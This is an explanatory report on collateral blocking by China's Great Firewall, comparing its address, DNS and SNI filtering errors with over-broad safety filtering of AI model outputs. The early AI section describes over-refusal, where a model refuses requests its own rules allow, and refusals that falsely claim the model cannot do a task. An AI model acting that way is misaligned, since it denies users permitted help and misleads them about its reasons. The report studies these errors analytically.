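# Collateral blocking in China's Great Firewall and over-broad filtering of AI outputs

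## How the Great Firewall blocks traffic and how AI outputs are filtered

The Great Firewall (GFW) is the set of network devices that inspect and block internet traffic crossing China's border. The idea dates from a state programme of the late 1990s called the Golden Shield project. *GFWeb*, a measurement study of the GFW's web filters (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024), describes the devices as centrally managed and located in the networks that link China to the rest of the internet. The GFW often blocks more than its operator intends. This collateral blocking, or overblocking, happens when other material shares the property that the GFW uses to identify its target. Companies that offer AI models also filter what users ask and what the models write, and these filters stop harmless material too. Whether the two kinds of error have a common cause depends on what each filter examines, and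 when.

### One visit to a website

Machines on the internet find each other by IP addresses, numbers that each identify a machine. Names such as example.com are there for people's convenience. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) describes how a browser loads a page. The browser looks up the IP address for the name, opens a connection to that address, and then asks for the page.

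The lookup goes through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The user's computer sends a short query containing the site's name, traditionally without encryption, and accepts the first answer that comes back. The GFW's devices inspect passing queries, and when one contains a listed name, they send the user a forged answer with a false IP address. They don't remove the true answer, but they are usually closer to the user than the real DNS server, so the forged answer tends to arrive first. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple demonstration in which queries are sent to an unused address in China, where nothing should reply. A query for an ordinary name gets no answer, but a query for a censored name does.

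A DNS query contains the site's name but not the page the user wants, so a forged answer blocks the whole site. It can also misdirect mail or traffic to any other service that depends on the same name.

Once the browser has an address, it opens a connection using TCP, the protocol that keeps a stream of packets complete and in order. The two sides exchange three short packets before any content moves. Every packet carries its destination address in readable form, even when its contents are encrypted, because routers need the address to deliver it. A censor who controls a router along the way can drop every packet bound for a listed address, and the user then waits until the browser times out. Hall and colleagues list packet dropping among the GFW's primary techniques. It works against any protocol that runs over IP, though they put the practical limit at a few thousand addresses. It is also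 crude, because one address often serves many unrelated websites, which researchers call co-location.

Because several sites can share a server, the browser must next tell the server which site it wants. Plain HTTP sends the site's name in the Host header, alongside the path of the page, and leaves the whole exchange readable, so the GFW can match the name against a list and also search for keywords. HTTPS encrypts the path and the content, but the server needs the site's name to choose which certificate to present before encryption can begin. The browser's first message under TLS, the encryption protocol, therefore normally includes the name in a readable field called the Server Name Indication (SNI). A censor who objects to one page on an HTTPS site can read only the site's name.

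According to *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024), the GFW follows the connection from its first packet and, when a listed name appears in either field, injects three forged reset packets toward the user and three toward the server. A reset normally signals that the other side has stopped sending, and a computer that accepts one closes the connection. For some time afterwards, the GFW also disrupts new connections between the same user and the same port on the same server, even innocuous ones, because this later blocking depends on the addresses and port rather than the name.

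Some traffic, such as the encrypted streams of tools that people use to get around censorship, has no useful name to filter by. Censors use deep packet inspection on this traffic, which examines its contents and shape, including the size and timing of packets, as well as its address. China also uses active probing, in which the censor's own machine contacts a suspected server and tries to connect using the tool's protocol. If the server replies in that protocol, the censor has confirmed that it runs the tool.

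### One request to an AI model

A safety classifier usually checks a prompt before it reaches the large language model, which writes its answer one small unit, or token, at a time. The classifier is a separate model that scores inputs or outputs and blocks those that score above a threshold. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, covers four main categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) at several levels of severity. If a prompt falls in a filtered category and level, the user gets an error instead of an answer. Google also describes filters that stop prompts before they reach its Gemini models.

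The model itself may still refuse a prompt that gets through. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and the model writes the refusal as ordinary text in place of an answer. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of models on biological research prompts, separates direct refusals, which decline openly, from indirect ones, which deflect or address a narrower version of the task. The stated reasons it catalogues include that the model cannot do the task, rather than that it should not, and a user may well mistake this for a lack of ability. Over-refusal is a model's refusal of a request that its own rules allow.

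A filter then checks any answer the model gives. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the AI company Anthropic built a system with one classifier for the input and another that reads the output as the model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier. It scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens together with the prompt, because text that looks harmless by itself can mean something different as a reply to that prompt.

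How much a classifier blocks depends on its threshold, which the customer can sometimes set. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the Gemini filters give each answer one score for the probability that it is harmful and another for how severe the harm would be. A text can score high on one and low on the other. Customers choose the level at which blocking starts, and these filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Customers cannot set a threshold for the separate filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information.

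Filters differ in how much of a stopped answer the user sees. Microsoft sends a streamed answer in segments and stops when the classifier flags something, so the user keeps the beginning. Without streaming, the user normally gets nothing. Google's filter empties the answer field and gives the model no feedback. According to Microsoft's documentation, requests still go through unfiltered if the filtering system is down. The GFW's DNS blocking has a similar weakness, because a forged answer that arrives late does not replace the true one.

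The simplest layer is the word-list filter, a fixed rule that stops any input or output containing a listed string. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes one offered by Amazon's cloud business. Customers can list up to 10,000 items of at most three words each, and the filter looks for exact matches in prompts, responses or both. When it finds a match, it substitutes a message the customer wrote in advance. Google has a separate code for prompts blocked over terms on a "terminology blocklist", and Microsoft includes blocklists in its default safety settings.

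Of these layers, only a block on the prompt, by classifier or word list, acts before the model has written anything. An output filter acts on a partial or complete answer. A trained refusal differs from both because the model writes it instead of an answer. To count errors, a provider could in principle read the answers its output filter withheld and judge whether they were harmless, but for a refusal it would have only the request to judge by.

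### Counting the errors

A blocking criterion is the property a filter tests to decide what to block, which may be an address, a string of characters, or a statistical resemblance. It is almost never what the operator cares about, because no device can test a packet for political danger or a sentence for the harm it will later cause. The operator instead picks a testable property that tends to accompany the target. Because the match is imperfect, the filter stops some harmless material (false positives) and misses some targets (false negatives). *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert et al., 2025) calls these errors overblocking and underblocking, respectively.

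Suppose a filter handles 10,000 items, of which 100 really belong to the target. The numbers are invented.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that belong to the target, here 1%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of blocked items that belong to the target, 90 out of 288, or about 31%. The operator can therefore truthfully report that the filter leaves 98% of harmless material alone, even though more than two thirds of what it blocks is harmless. Precision falls as targets become rarer, even if the false positive rate stays the same.

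One also has to choose what counts as an item, which may be a website, a connection, a prompt or a whole conversation. Blocking an address that serves a thousand little-visited sites is a large error if one counts sites but a small one if one counts visits.

### Accident, purpose and the width of the target

These rates mean little until someone has decided what is meant to be blocked. Hall and colleagues divide censorship into three steps: prescription, which is deciding what kind of material to censor; identification, which is picking that material out in traffic; and interference, which is blocking it. Much of the confusion about overblocking comes from treating prescription and identification as the same step.

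If a government wants to silence one newspaper and its filter blocks that newspaper's site, the block is intentional and involves no error of scope, however objectionable it may be. If the filter blocks by IP address and also cuts off a bakery's site on the same server, the bakery's site is collateral. If the government instead forbids all foreign news and the filter blocks a foreign football magazine, the filter has correctly applied a broad rule, though a reader might call this overblocking. The same distinction applies to AI models. If a developer's policy rules out every question about pathogens, refusing a question about vaccines follows from the policy. If the policy allows vaccine questions and the model refuses one anyway, that is over-refusal. Better identification would help prevent the bakery's block and the over-refusal, but unblocking the football magazine would require a different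 rule.

In practice, outside observers find it hard to distinguish intended from collateral blocking, because they can see the block but have to guess the intention. Barnes and colleagues point out that a purpose may pass through laws, regulations and network operators' policies before it becomes a working filter, and that each step can introduce unintended consequences. Blocking may therefore become too broad at the legal or policy stage, before any device applies it.

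Collateral damage can be foreseen, and Wendzel and colleagues report a general model of censorship in which the censor weighs it before deciding whether to block. In 2020 the GFW began to block every connection that used encrypted SNI, an extension that hides the site's name from observers. The censor seems to have fully accepted the damage to innocuous connections. With the name hidden, the GFW could no longer single out particular sites, and Hall and colleagues interpret such blocking as a way to discourage use of the extension altogether. On that reading, the extension itself had become the target, and the harmless connections were blocked deliberately.

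The GFW can also disrupt traffic by malfunctioning, but such errors are little evidence of how broad its rules are when they work correctly. In January 2014, a faulty DNS setting led the GFW to direct all requests passing through it to a single domain, an incident that Hall and colleagues describe as possibly the largest internet outage in history.

Collateral blocking in the strict sense takes a different form depending on whether the filter tests for an address, a string or a resemblance. Address blocking is the least precise, since it blocks everything at an address regardless of content. None of the AI layers described above uses a comparable test. String matching is narrower, and both systems use it. The GFW matches names in DNS queries, Host headers and SNI fields, while word lists match phrases in prompts and answers. The breadth of a string rule depends on how it is written. For domain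 names, researchers describe it by the base domain, the shortest domain name that triggers the rule. A string rule causes collateral blocking when the listed characters also occur somewhere harmless. Filters that test for resemblance don't use a list. A GFW device that guesses the nature of an encrypted stream, a safety classifier and a model's trained refusal all respond to similarity with known kinds of cases, so they can block harmless things that closely resemble harmful ones.

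## Blocking by address: unrelated sites on the same server

A router decides where to send a packet by looking up its destination address in a table of routes. A null route is an entry that leads nowhere, so the router discards every packet bound for that address. *Splinternet Behind the Great Firewall of China* (Anderson, 2012) describes how the GFW spreads null routes from one central blacklist to all of China's internet providers. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. The GFW uses BGP to announce routes for the blacklisted addresses, which cause the providers' gateway routers to misdirect the traffic. Packets from a blocked address can still enter China, but a TCP connection can't open unless packets travel in both directions.

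Providers need no special equipment to block by address, and the extra routes hardly add to a router's work. The method depends on machines that the traffic has to pass through. ChinaFile's *Censorship* distinguishes such in-path equipment, which can drop a packet, from path-adjacent equipment, which sits beside the line. The GFW devices that forge DNS answers and resets can sit beside the line because they only add packets.

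A null route drops every packet sent to a blocked address, whatever the packet carries. Zittrain and Edelman's *Empirical Analysis of Internet Filtering in China*, based on tests from 2002, found that address blocking was then the GFW's main and oldest method. According to their *Technical Appendix*, it typically also stopped email to and from the blocked server, and could stop file transfers. It affected people outside China too, because some American providers sent traffic for Hong Kong through China, where routers dropped it if the destination was on the list. Anderson adds that users of foreign networks could lose the same sites if a Chinese provider passed the GFW's route announcements to those networks and the networks accepted them. A Pakistani block on YouTube once spread worldwide in this way.

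Until the late 1990s, blocking an address was a fairly exact way to block a website, because each site usually had its own server and address. That changed in 1997 with HTTP/1.1, whose Host header names the site the browser is requesting. This lets one server at one address host any number of unrelated sites, an arrangement called name-based hosting. The SNI field later did the same for encrypted connections. A router with a null route for an address drops the first packet of any connection to it, before the browser has sent the site's name, so every site at that address becomes unreachable.

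### How many sites share an address

Hoang, Niaki and colleagues (2020), in *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade*, measured how often websites share an address. Every day for two weeks in the summer of 2019, they looked up 8.6 million domain names from two rankings of popular websites. They ran the lookups from nine countries because large hosting networks give different addresses to users in different places. Of the addresses they found in IPv4, the older format that nearly all the sites used, 70.5% carried only one domain, but only 17.5% of the domains had an address to themselves.

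These figures seem to conflict, but one counts addresses and the other counts domains. Ten invented addresses reproduce both:

| Addresses | Sites on each | Sites in total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 | 33 |
| 10 | | 40 |

Seven of the ten addresses hold a single site, which is 70%. Only 7 of the 40 sites stand alone, which is 17.5%.

For collateral blocking, the count by site is more informative, because a censor starts from a site and blocks whatever address it has. If all 40 sites are equally likely to offend, there is a 33 in 40 chance that the offending site shares its address with ten others. On average, the censor will cut off 8.25 innocent sites. If the censor instead picked one of the ten addresses at random and objected to just one site on it, the average would be three.

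Sites are spread much less evenly across addresses on the real web than in the example. Hoang and colleagues found that 20% of domains shared an address with more than a thousand others, up from 6% in a comparable study from 2007. One address, which Google used for Blogspot blogs, hosted 382,000 domains. The sites with their own addresses were mostly popular, so blocking a shared address tends to affect sites with few visitors. The damage would therefore look smaller if measured by lost visits instead of lost sites.

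Other surveys found that an even higher proportion of domains share an address. *Web Sites Sharing IP Addresses* (Edelman, 2003) found that more than 87% of active domain names shared an address, and more than two thirds shared with at least fifty others. A study for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, put the figure at 97% for names ending in .com, .net and .org, as reported by ISPreview (2012). Each study used a different set of names, and Hoang and colleagues deliberately chose sites that people visit, so the figures don't form a trend.

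Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022) reports the greatest concentration of domain names on shared addresses. Engineers at Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest shared networks, looked up about 255 million names. Fewer than ten addresses were enough to reach some 51 million of them, and a hundred reached almost half. Cloudflare has a commercial reason to oppose address blocking, since its customers share addresses. The names also came largely from complete registry lists, which contain many domains that hardly anyone visits.

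Even an operator that wants to avoid blocking unrelated sites can't easily find out which sites share an address. DNS gives the address for a name, but no directory lists all the names for an address. Cloudflare points out that compiling one would require looking up every name in existence from every part of the world, and doing so repeatedly because sites move. In August 2022, thousands of unrelated sites became unreachable in Austria for two days after a court ordered internet providers to block 11 Cloudflare addresses to stop 14 websites accused of infringing copyright. Cloudflare learned the reason from the press. The court did not want to restrict the other sites, so this kind of error can happen even when the censor is neither secretive nor indifferent.

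### Do censored sites have many neighbours?

Averages over the whole web matter less if the sites that censors dislike usually don't share an address with other sites. Hoang and colleagues concluded that they usually don't, and that address-based censorship "will cause little to no collateral damage". They started with a list of 1,257 sites likely to be censored in many countries, maintained by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. They found 957 of these sites in their own data and looked up the addresses. Nearly 90% of the addresses hosted "only one sensitive domain", and the most crowded had 11.

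The wording suggests that Hoang and colleagues counted only other sites on the list. A maximum of 11 would also be very surprising if it covered every site, because a fifth of domains in the dataset share an address with more than a thousand others. The team repeated the exercise on two larger datasets. The first had about fourteen times as many names on IPv4 addresses, which should have increased the number of sites sharing each address, but the maximum fell to 6. In the second, with over a billion such names, it was 18. Maxima this low make sense if only listed sites count, because each dataset contained roughly 900 of them.

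On that reading, the figure measures how often one block would hit two intended targets. An address with one sensitive site counts the same whether it hosts no other sites or fifty thousand non-sensitive ones. The claim of little collateral damage may still be true, but this count can't support it.

Hoang and colleagues also examined address lists that security software uses to block attackers, and for these they appear to have counted all the domains. Almost half of the listed addresses carried one domain, and fewer than 10% carried more than a hundred. However, the people who compile such lists mostly try to keep false positives low, which a censor may not. The percentages are also shares of addresses, not of domains. Suppose a list has 100 addresses, 91 with one domain each and nine with a thousand each. The 91 look harmless to block, but the other nine account for 99% of the domains that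 the list cuts off.

### What address blocks in China have hit

The first large survey of the GFW, in 2002, already showed collateral damage from its own blocks. Zittrain and Edelman requested about 204,000 websites through connections in China and found 18,931 blocked. They counted a site as blocked if it failed from at least two places on at least two occasions while remaining reachable from the United States. They found 308 blocked sites with different names and different content at a single address belonging to Dotster, a domain registrar. A representative of another registrar, eNom, told them that China had blocked its main forwarding server and with it hundreds of thousands of domain names. That figure is eNom's own, and many of the names may have led to sites with little content.

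The web server of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) became unreachable from China in the same period. According to Anderson, the GFW blocked the server's address because www.falundafa.org, a banned site, resolved to it. The site belonged to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has outlawed. The block also cut off OpenCourseWare, MIT's free collection of teaching materials, and the GFW lifted it after an outcry. In an announcement from Harvard Law School at the time, Zittrain suggested instead that the GFW might have objected to a student's home page or to encryption software on the server. In both accounts, the rest of the university's site, "from admissions to athletics" in Zittrain's words, was collateral damage.

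If Anderson's account is right, MIT need not have hosted anything for Falun Gong. The owner of a domain name chooses the address in its DNS record and can enter one that belongs to somebody else. A censor who blocks whatever address a forbidden name points to therefore gives that name's owner some control over what else is blocked. Anderson presents the MIT case as an example of a censored site deliberately causing collateral damage.

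Chai, Ghafari and Houmansadr, in *On the Importance of Encrypted-SNI (ESNI) to Censorship Circumvention*, made the fullest count in 2019. They took the million most popular websites and tested each for three kinds of blocking: by DNS, by SNI and by address. To detect address blocking, they tried to connect to each site's address from a server in China and another in the United States. If only the American server could connect, they treated the address as blocked. They found 47,069 blocked sites in all:

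| How the GFW blocked the site | Sites |
|---|---|
| By address only | 22,859 |
| By address and also by name (DNS, SNI or both) | 16,928 |
| By name only | 7,282 |
| Total | 47,069 |

Most sites in the first row are probably collateral damage. Chai and colleagues visited a sample of them and found that most looked innocent, while other sites on the same addresses had plainly sensitive content. They also argue that the GFW normally blocks a targeted site through DNS first, so a site missing from the DNS list is unlikely to be a target. This argument is weaker because their data show that the GFW's lists are inconsistent. For example, 2,764 sites were blocked through DNS but not through SNI filtering, and a lack of HTTPS explained only some of these.

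If every site in the first row was collateral and every other blocked site was a target, the GFW's address blocks stopped about 2.3% of the harmless sites in the top million, and their precision was about 43%, meaning that more than half of the sites they stopped were harmless. The real precision would be higher if some of the 22,859 sites were deliberate targets blocked by address alone, or if some were themselves refusing visitors from China. Such refusals look the same as GFW blocking from outside, and Chai and colleagues, who had only one vantage point in China, could not fully separate the two.

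*Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* (2024) describes later tests, run from several cities, of some 32,500 domains that were not on the study's starting list of potentially censored sites. The researchers kept only sites that failed consistently over four months, then used a second tool to see how each connection failed. They confirmed that the GFW had blocked 527 domains by name. For another 718, the TCP connection failed although most of the names triggered no filter, and the researchers suspect that the GFW had blocked their addresses.

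The same kind of failure occurred in cities where the GFW does not operate. The researchers counted 657 domains that failed this way from Beijing and 669 from Shanghai, but also 118 from Tokyo, 184 from Taipei and 299 from one of two servers in Hong Kong. That Hong Kong server is the best comparison because the same cloud company ran it and the two mainland servers. If Beijing's total includes as many ordinary failures as Hong Kong's, the GFW accounts for roughly 360 of the 657. With Tokyo as the baseline, it accounts for about 540. Address blocking was common on either estimate, but the figure of 718 is better treated as an upper limit for this sample.

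### Short blocks after a forbidden name, and a blocked port

After the GFW resets a connection over a forbidden name, it also blocks by address and port for a short period. Researchers call this residual blocking. In tests by Chai and colleagues, if the user's computer tried to open a new connection during this period, the GFW sent back a forged reply with a wrong sequence number. It answered other packets with resets. The block lasted 60 seconds in those tests, 90 seconds in earlier measurements, and up to 350 seconds in the *GFWeb* study.

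Someone who follows a link to a forbidden site on a shared server also loses access to every other site on that server for a minute or more. The rule identifies users only by address, so people who share a public address, as in an office or student residence, can presumably trigger it for each other. This does much less damage than a null route, which affects the whole country until somebody removes it. Researchers might still count an innocent site as blocked because they tested a forbidden one just before it. Chai and colleagues avoided this by using a different port for every test within the 60 seconds.

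On 20 August 2025 the GFW disrupted traffic by port number alone, regardless of the address or the site's name. *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (Wu, 2025) recorded forged resets from about 00:34 to 01:48 Beijing time on all connections to port 443, the port that HTTPS normally uses. Other common ports, including port 80 for unencrypted web pages, kept working. For connections from inside China, the user's first packet triggered the resets. For connections from abroad, the GFW reacted only when a Chinese server replied. The block interrupted ordinary encrypted browsing across the border for about 74 minutes.

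Nobody outside the GFW knows why this happened. Wu compared the forged packets with those of known GFW devices and found no exact match, so they came from either a new device or a known one in an unfamiliar or faulty configuration. If this was a deliberate test, the GFW's operators were willing to stop nearly all foreign web traffic for over an hour. If it was a configuration mistake, it would resemble the DNS failure of January 2014 and tell us little about how broad the normal rules are.

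### Collateral freedom

Sharing a server can also protect a site, because a censor may leave it alone if blocking it would cut off thousands of businesses. Activists call this collateral freedom. GreatFire.org, a group that opposes Chinese censorship, relied on this protection when it placed copies of blocked websites on large commercial content delivery networks (CDNs). A CDN keeps copies of its customers' sites on servers around the world, and many customers share each server.

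Some evidence suggests that the deterrent works. In 2015 Holowczak and Houmansadr published CacheBrowser, a study of how China censors material on CDNs. According to a summary by Lantern, which develops anti-censorship software, they tested six networks and found no blocked server addresses. The GFW used forged DNS answers instead. One of the six, Akamai, had about 170,000 shared servers, and blocking even one server's address would have affected many unrelated publishers.

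Data from Chai and colleagues support the same conclusion, though their paper does not make this comparison. About 101,000 of the top million sites used Cloudflare and supported encrypted SNI. The GFW filtered 66 of these by SNI but had blocked none of their addresses. It had blocked the addresses of 78% of the other 21,380 sites it filtered by SNI. This gap is unlikely to be chance. The 66 sites may have mattered less to the censor, but the obvious difference is that blocking their addresses would have affected many more of the other sites sharing those addresses.

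The protection was not complete, as Chai and colleagues also found 47 blocked Cloudflare addresses, which at least 85 of the top million sites shared. The GFW did not filter any of the 85 by SNI, so its target may well have been something else on those addresses. Chai and colleagues suggest the GFW will block a shared address if the number of harmless sites on it is manageable. The blocked addresses averaged fewer than two popular sites each, which fits that explanation, although the count may have missed many smaller sites.

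In November 2014 the GFW blocked every name under edgecastcdn.net, a domain belonging to EdgeCast, a large CDN that Verizon owned. China appeared willing to accept the collateral damage that the activists had expected to deter it. The block affected EdgeCast's unrelated customers as well as GreatFire.org's copies. The Atlantic magazine's site became unavailable in China, and Firefox users there could no longer install add-ons. Lento Yip, chairman of the Hong Kong Internet Service Providers Association, told Newsday that it was no surprise China could "bear this 'collateral damage'", given that it already blocked Google and Facebook.

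But the GFW did not block EdgeCast's addresses. *CloudFlare moving into Chinese market*, a mailing-list post, points out that it only forged DNS answers for one domain, without dropping packets to EdgeCast's servers or resetting connections to them. The author calls DNS forgery the mildest of the GFW's known techniques and suggests that the GFW could not have tolerated the effects of blocking the whole network. Nobody can confirm that from outside, but the choice of method does suggest that the censor was willing to harm many EdgeCast customers but not all of them. EdgeCast is therefore an example of an over-broad name rule, and poor evidence that the GFW will block a major CDN by address.

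A censor can also attack a shared host instead of blocking it. Citizen Lab's *China's Great Cannon* (2015) describes a separate tool, located alongside the GFW, that helped flood two targets with traffic in March 2015. The targets were GitHub, where programmers worldwide share code, and servers that GreatFire.org had rented to make blocked sites accessible. If such a flood overwhelms a shared host, its other customers lose service too, including those outside China.

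The more people use neighbouring sites, the more those sites deter blocking. Almost 11% of the top million sites supported encrypted SNI in 2019, but browsers used it in fewer than 0.01% of their opening TLS messages. When the GFW blocked it outright in 2020, the block therefore disrupted very little traffic. Chai and colleagues had warned that an early block was possible and argued that the extension needed to become popular before anyone advertised its value against censorship.

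Some governments have tolerated far more damage than these cases involve. Cloudflare cites a review by the European Information Society Institute, a Slovak non-profit, which classed as collateral 97% of the about 6.5 million internet resources that Russia had blocked by June 2017. In 2018 Russia blocked millions of addresses to try to stop the messaging app Telegram. The activists' theory of collateral freedom assumes that censors want to avoid such damage, but the Russian authorities evidently cared less about it than the theory requires.

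Hosting companies limit how far they will help censored sites avoid blocking. In 2018 Google and Amazon stopped supporting domain fronting, which hid a connection's real destination behind the name of a popular service on the same network. Chai and colleagues expect censors to put similar pressure on CDNs that support encrypted SNI. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the risk of collateral damage may already have made hosting companies unwilling to place censored sites alongside ordinary ones. Sensitive sites would then share their addresses with few others, and the GFW could block those addresses with little collateral damage.

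## Blocking by string: domain names that contain a forbidden name

### A missing dot

The Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing, registered torproject.org, so it also controls every name that ends in .torproject.org, such as www.torproject.org. A rule that blocks only this site has to match torproject.org itself and any name that ends in .torproject.org. The GFW's DNS filter used to block the site with the pattern *torproject.org, where the asterisk stands for any characters or none. Hoang and Feamster explain that this pattern also matched mentorproject.org and ventilatorproject.org, which have no connection with Tor, because it did not require a dot before "torproject".

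A pattern can be too open at the other end as well. If nothing marks where the name must stop, the rule will also match torproject.organic (an invented name, though .organic is a real ending). The possible rules differ in which of these names they block:

| Rule | torproject.org | www.torproject.org | mentorproject.org | torproject.organic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name only | yes | no | no | no |
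| Name and its subdomains | yes | yes | no | no |
| Name and its subdomains, open at the end | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Anything that ends with the string | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Anything that contains the string | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Inferring a rule from outside

The GFW's operators don't publish their rules, so researchers have to work them out from the names that the GFW blocks. For an anonymous study, *Towards a Comprehensive Picture of the Great Firewall's DNS Censorship* (2014), researchers first shortened each blocked name by binary search until they had the part that triggered the forged answer. They then added random strings before and after that part and tested the results. In *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (2021), Hoang, Niaki and colleagues extended the second step to nine tests per name, one of the name alone and eight of variants.

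Suppose the random string is xk7q. If the GFW forges an answer for xk7q.torproject.org but not for xk7qtorproject.org, the pattern includes the dot before torproject.org; if it forges answers for both, the pattern doesn't include that dot. A forged answer for torproject.orgxk7q means that the pattern allows extra characters at the end, and variants with random strings on both sides show whether it allows them at both ends at once. Nobody can have listed these names individually, because the researchers have just made them up, so any forged answer must come from the pattern.

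Hoang and colleagues count a blocked name as overblocked if it contains a rule's base domain without being a subdomain of it.

### 41,000 unrelated domains

To apply this method on a large scale, Hoang and colleagues built GFWatch, a system that tests domain names against the GFW's DNS filter. A machine in the United States sends queries to two computers in China that never reply, so any answer is forged. The queries can be sent from outside China because the filter inspects traffic in both directions. GFWatch tests each name at least three times a day because packets get lost and the GFW sometimes fails under heavy load. It then confirms each block from inside China.

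Between April and December 2020, GFWatch tested 534 million domains, mostly from registries' complete lists, and found that the GFW blocked 311,000 of them. These blocks resulted from rules for 138,700 base domains. About 41,000 of the blocked domains were unrelated to the base domain they matched.

Three base domains accounted for about 15,000 of these errors. The rule for 919.com blocked 11,227 unrelated names, such as 455919.com. The rule for jetos.com blocked 2,346. The Portuguese words for projects and objects, "projetos" and "objetos", both end in "jetos", so the rule blocked businesses with names like ccmprojetos.com. A rule for sscenter.net also blocked chesscenter.net and dentalwellnesscenter.net.

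The third, 33a.com, blocked 1,837 names, and some of their owners could not see the resemblance. DNS traditionally handles only unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens, so software converts a name with other characters into a code that begins with "xn--". Some of these codes end in 33a. About 1,200 of the 41,000 unrelated domains were names encoded this way.

Most of the ten base domains that caused the most collateral blocking no longer hosted anything, but the GFW still blocked working sites whose names contained them. Hoang and colleagues considered whether the GFW might instead be using an approximate lookup, a fast method that occasionally matches names that are not on the list. They tested 200 million random names that did not exist, and the GFW blocked none of them.

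If the other 270,000 blocked domains were all real targets, the DNS filter's precision was about 87%, and it blocked roughly one in 13,000 of the harmless domains tested. The harm was probably smaller than the count of 41,000 suggests, because only 25,600 of the unrelated domains had any DNS record, and some of those may have led only to placeholder pages. Hoang and Feamster's later description of the 41,000 as "innocuous websites" is too strong. For the owner of a working site, though, this error is harder to escape than a block on a shared IP address, because the owner has to change the domain name rather than just move to another server.

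The count also leaves out a different kind of overblocking, because it treats every subdomain of a base domain as an intended target. Many of the blocked names were blogs under blogspot.com and tumblr.com, or applications under appspot.com, where Google hosts its customers' software, and they belong to unrelated people. If the censor objected to only some of them, the rest were collateral damage, even though the rule included the dot that limits matches to subdomains of the base domain.

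The GFW also blocked cs.colorado.edu, the domain of the University of Colorado's computer science department, but not colorado.edu itself. The department's home page had moved elsewhere by then, but the rule also covered moodle.cs.colorado.edu, a site for course materials, when the pandemic had moved most teaching online. Hoang and colleagues were "puzzled" by the block and treat it as overblocking, which is plausible, but nobody outside the GFW knows what the rule was for. The reason is clearer for scratch.mit.edu, the home of a programming language for children. The GFW blocked it in August 2020 over some material considered anti-China, and about three million Chinese users lost access to the whole site.

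### The correction

The missing dots were an old problem. The anonymous study of 2014 found that a rule for facebook.com also blocked purefacebook.com, and its counts can be set beside those from GFWatch:

| Form of rule | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name only | 1 | 11,800 |
| Name and its subdomains | 856 | 113,800 |
| Name and its subdomains, open at the end | 335 | 1,400 |
| Anything that ends with the string | 10,461 | 10,900 |
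| Anything that contains the string | 2,803 | 696 |
| Other | 39 | 4 |
| Total (2020 figures rounded) | 14,495 | 138,700 |

In 2014 about 92% of the rules lacked the dot at the front, and by 2020 only about 8% did. But the number of rules without the dot fell only from roughly 13,300 in the first study to 11,600 in the second. The simplest explanation is that the operators started writing new rules correctly and left the old ones alone. The two studies tested different sets of names, so this is not certain, but 33a.com was among the ten most damaging rules in both. The anonymous researchers had already blamed the variety of patterns on "long-term, non-deliberative management".

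The operators later repaired most of the worst old rules. Hoang and colleagues revisited the earlier findings using data from GFWeb, the successor to GFWatch, which tested the GFW's web filters between February 2022 and September 2023. The ten worst DNS rules had caused more than 24,000 of the 41,000 errors, and nine of them now had the dot. Most rules in the HTTP and HTTPS filters were also specific, although a few in the HTTP filter, such as *archive.today, were still too broad. The researchers concluded that the GFW had largely solved the problem. They based this on the ten worst rules and the general form of the others, and did not count the unrelated domains again.

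More recent measurements mostly agree. In *A Wall Behind A Wall*, Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025) inferred the GFW's rules for the SNI field from tests that ran until March 2025. About 1.6% of the rules lacked the dot at the front. Another 3.8% had the dot but were open at the end, which Wu and colleagues consider a likely mistake. However, an open end could be useful to the censor, since a rule for google.com would then also block google.com.hk. *GFWeb* counts rules that cover a site's country versions as correctly written.

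Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) report a newer but smaller DNS test in *Geedge Cases*. They extracted 6.9 million domain names from the leaked files of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship equipment, and tested them from Guangzhou and Nanjing. The GFW blocked 218,339 of them. The researchers did not look for domains blocked by mistake because they contain a forbidden name, or infer the rules behind the blocks, so the result can't update the figure of 41,000.

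The repair is the best evidence that the missing dots were mistakes, because an operator who wanted to block chess clubs and Brazilian firms would have had no reason to add the dot. In 2021 Hoang and colleagues could not say whether the overblocking was intentional, but they argued that the operators must have known about it because it had lasted for months. The repair came after the GFWatch paper urged the operators to revise their rules, but nobody has shown that the paper led to it.

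### Whole suffixes in Henan

While the GFW's rules were becoming narrower, a provincial filter adopted broader ones. In August 2023, people in Henan, one of China's most populous provinces, began reporting that they could not open websites that worked elsewhere in the country. Wu and colleagues rented servers in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and found a second firewall that reads the SNI and Host fields of connections leaving the province. They sent test connections from Zhengzhou to other Chinese cities so that the traffic would reach the Henan firewall but not the GFW at the border.

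They then tested 227 million domains every week from December 2023 to March 2025, except for about seven months in 2024. In that time the Henan firewall blocked 4.2 million domains, and the GFW blocked 741,542. Only 479,247 were on both lists.

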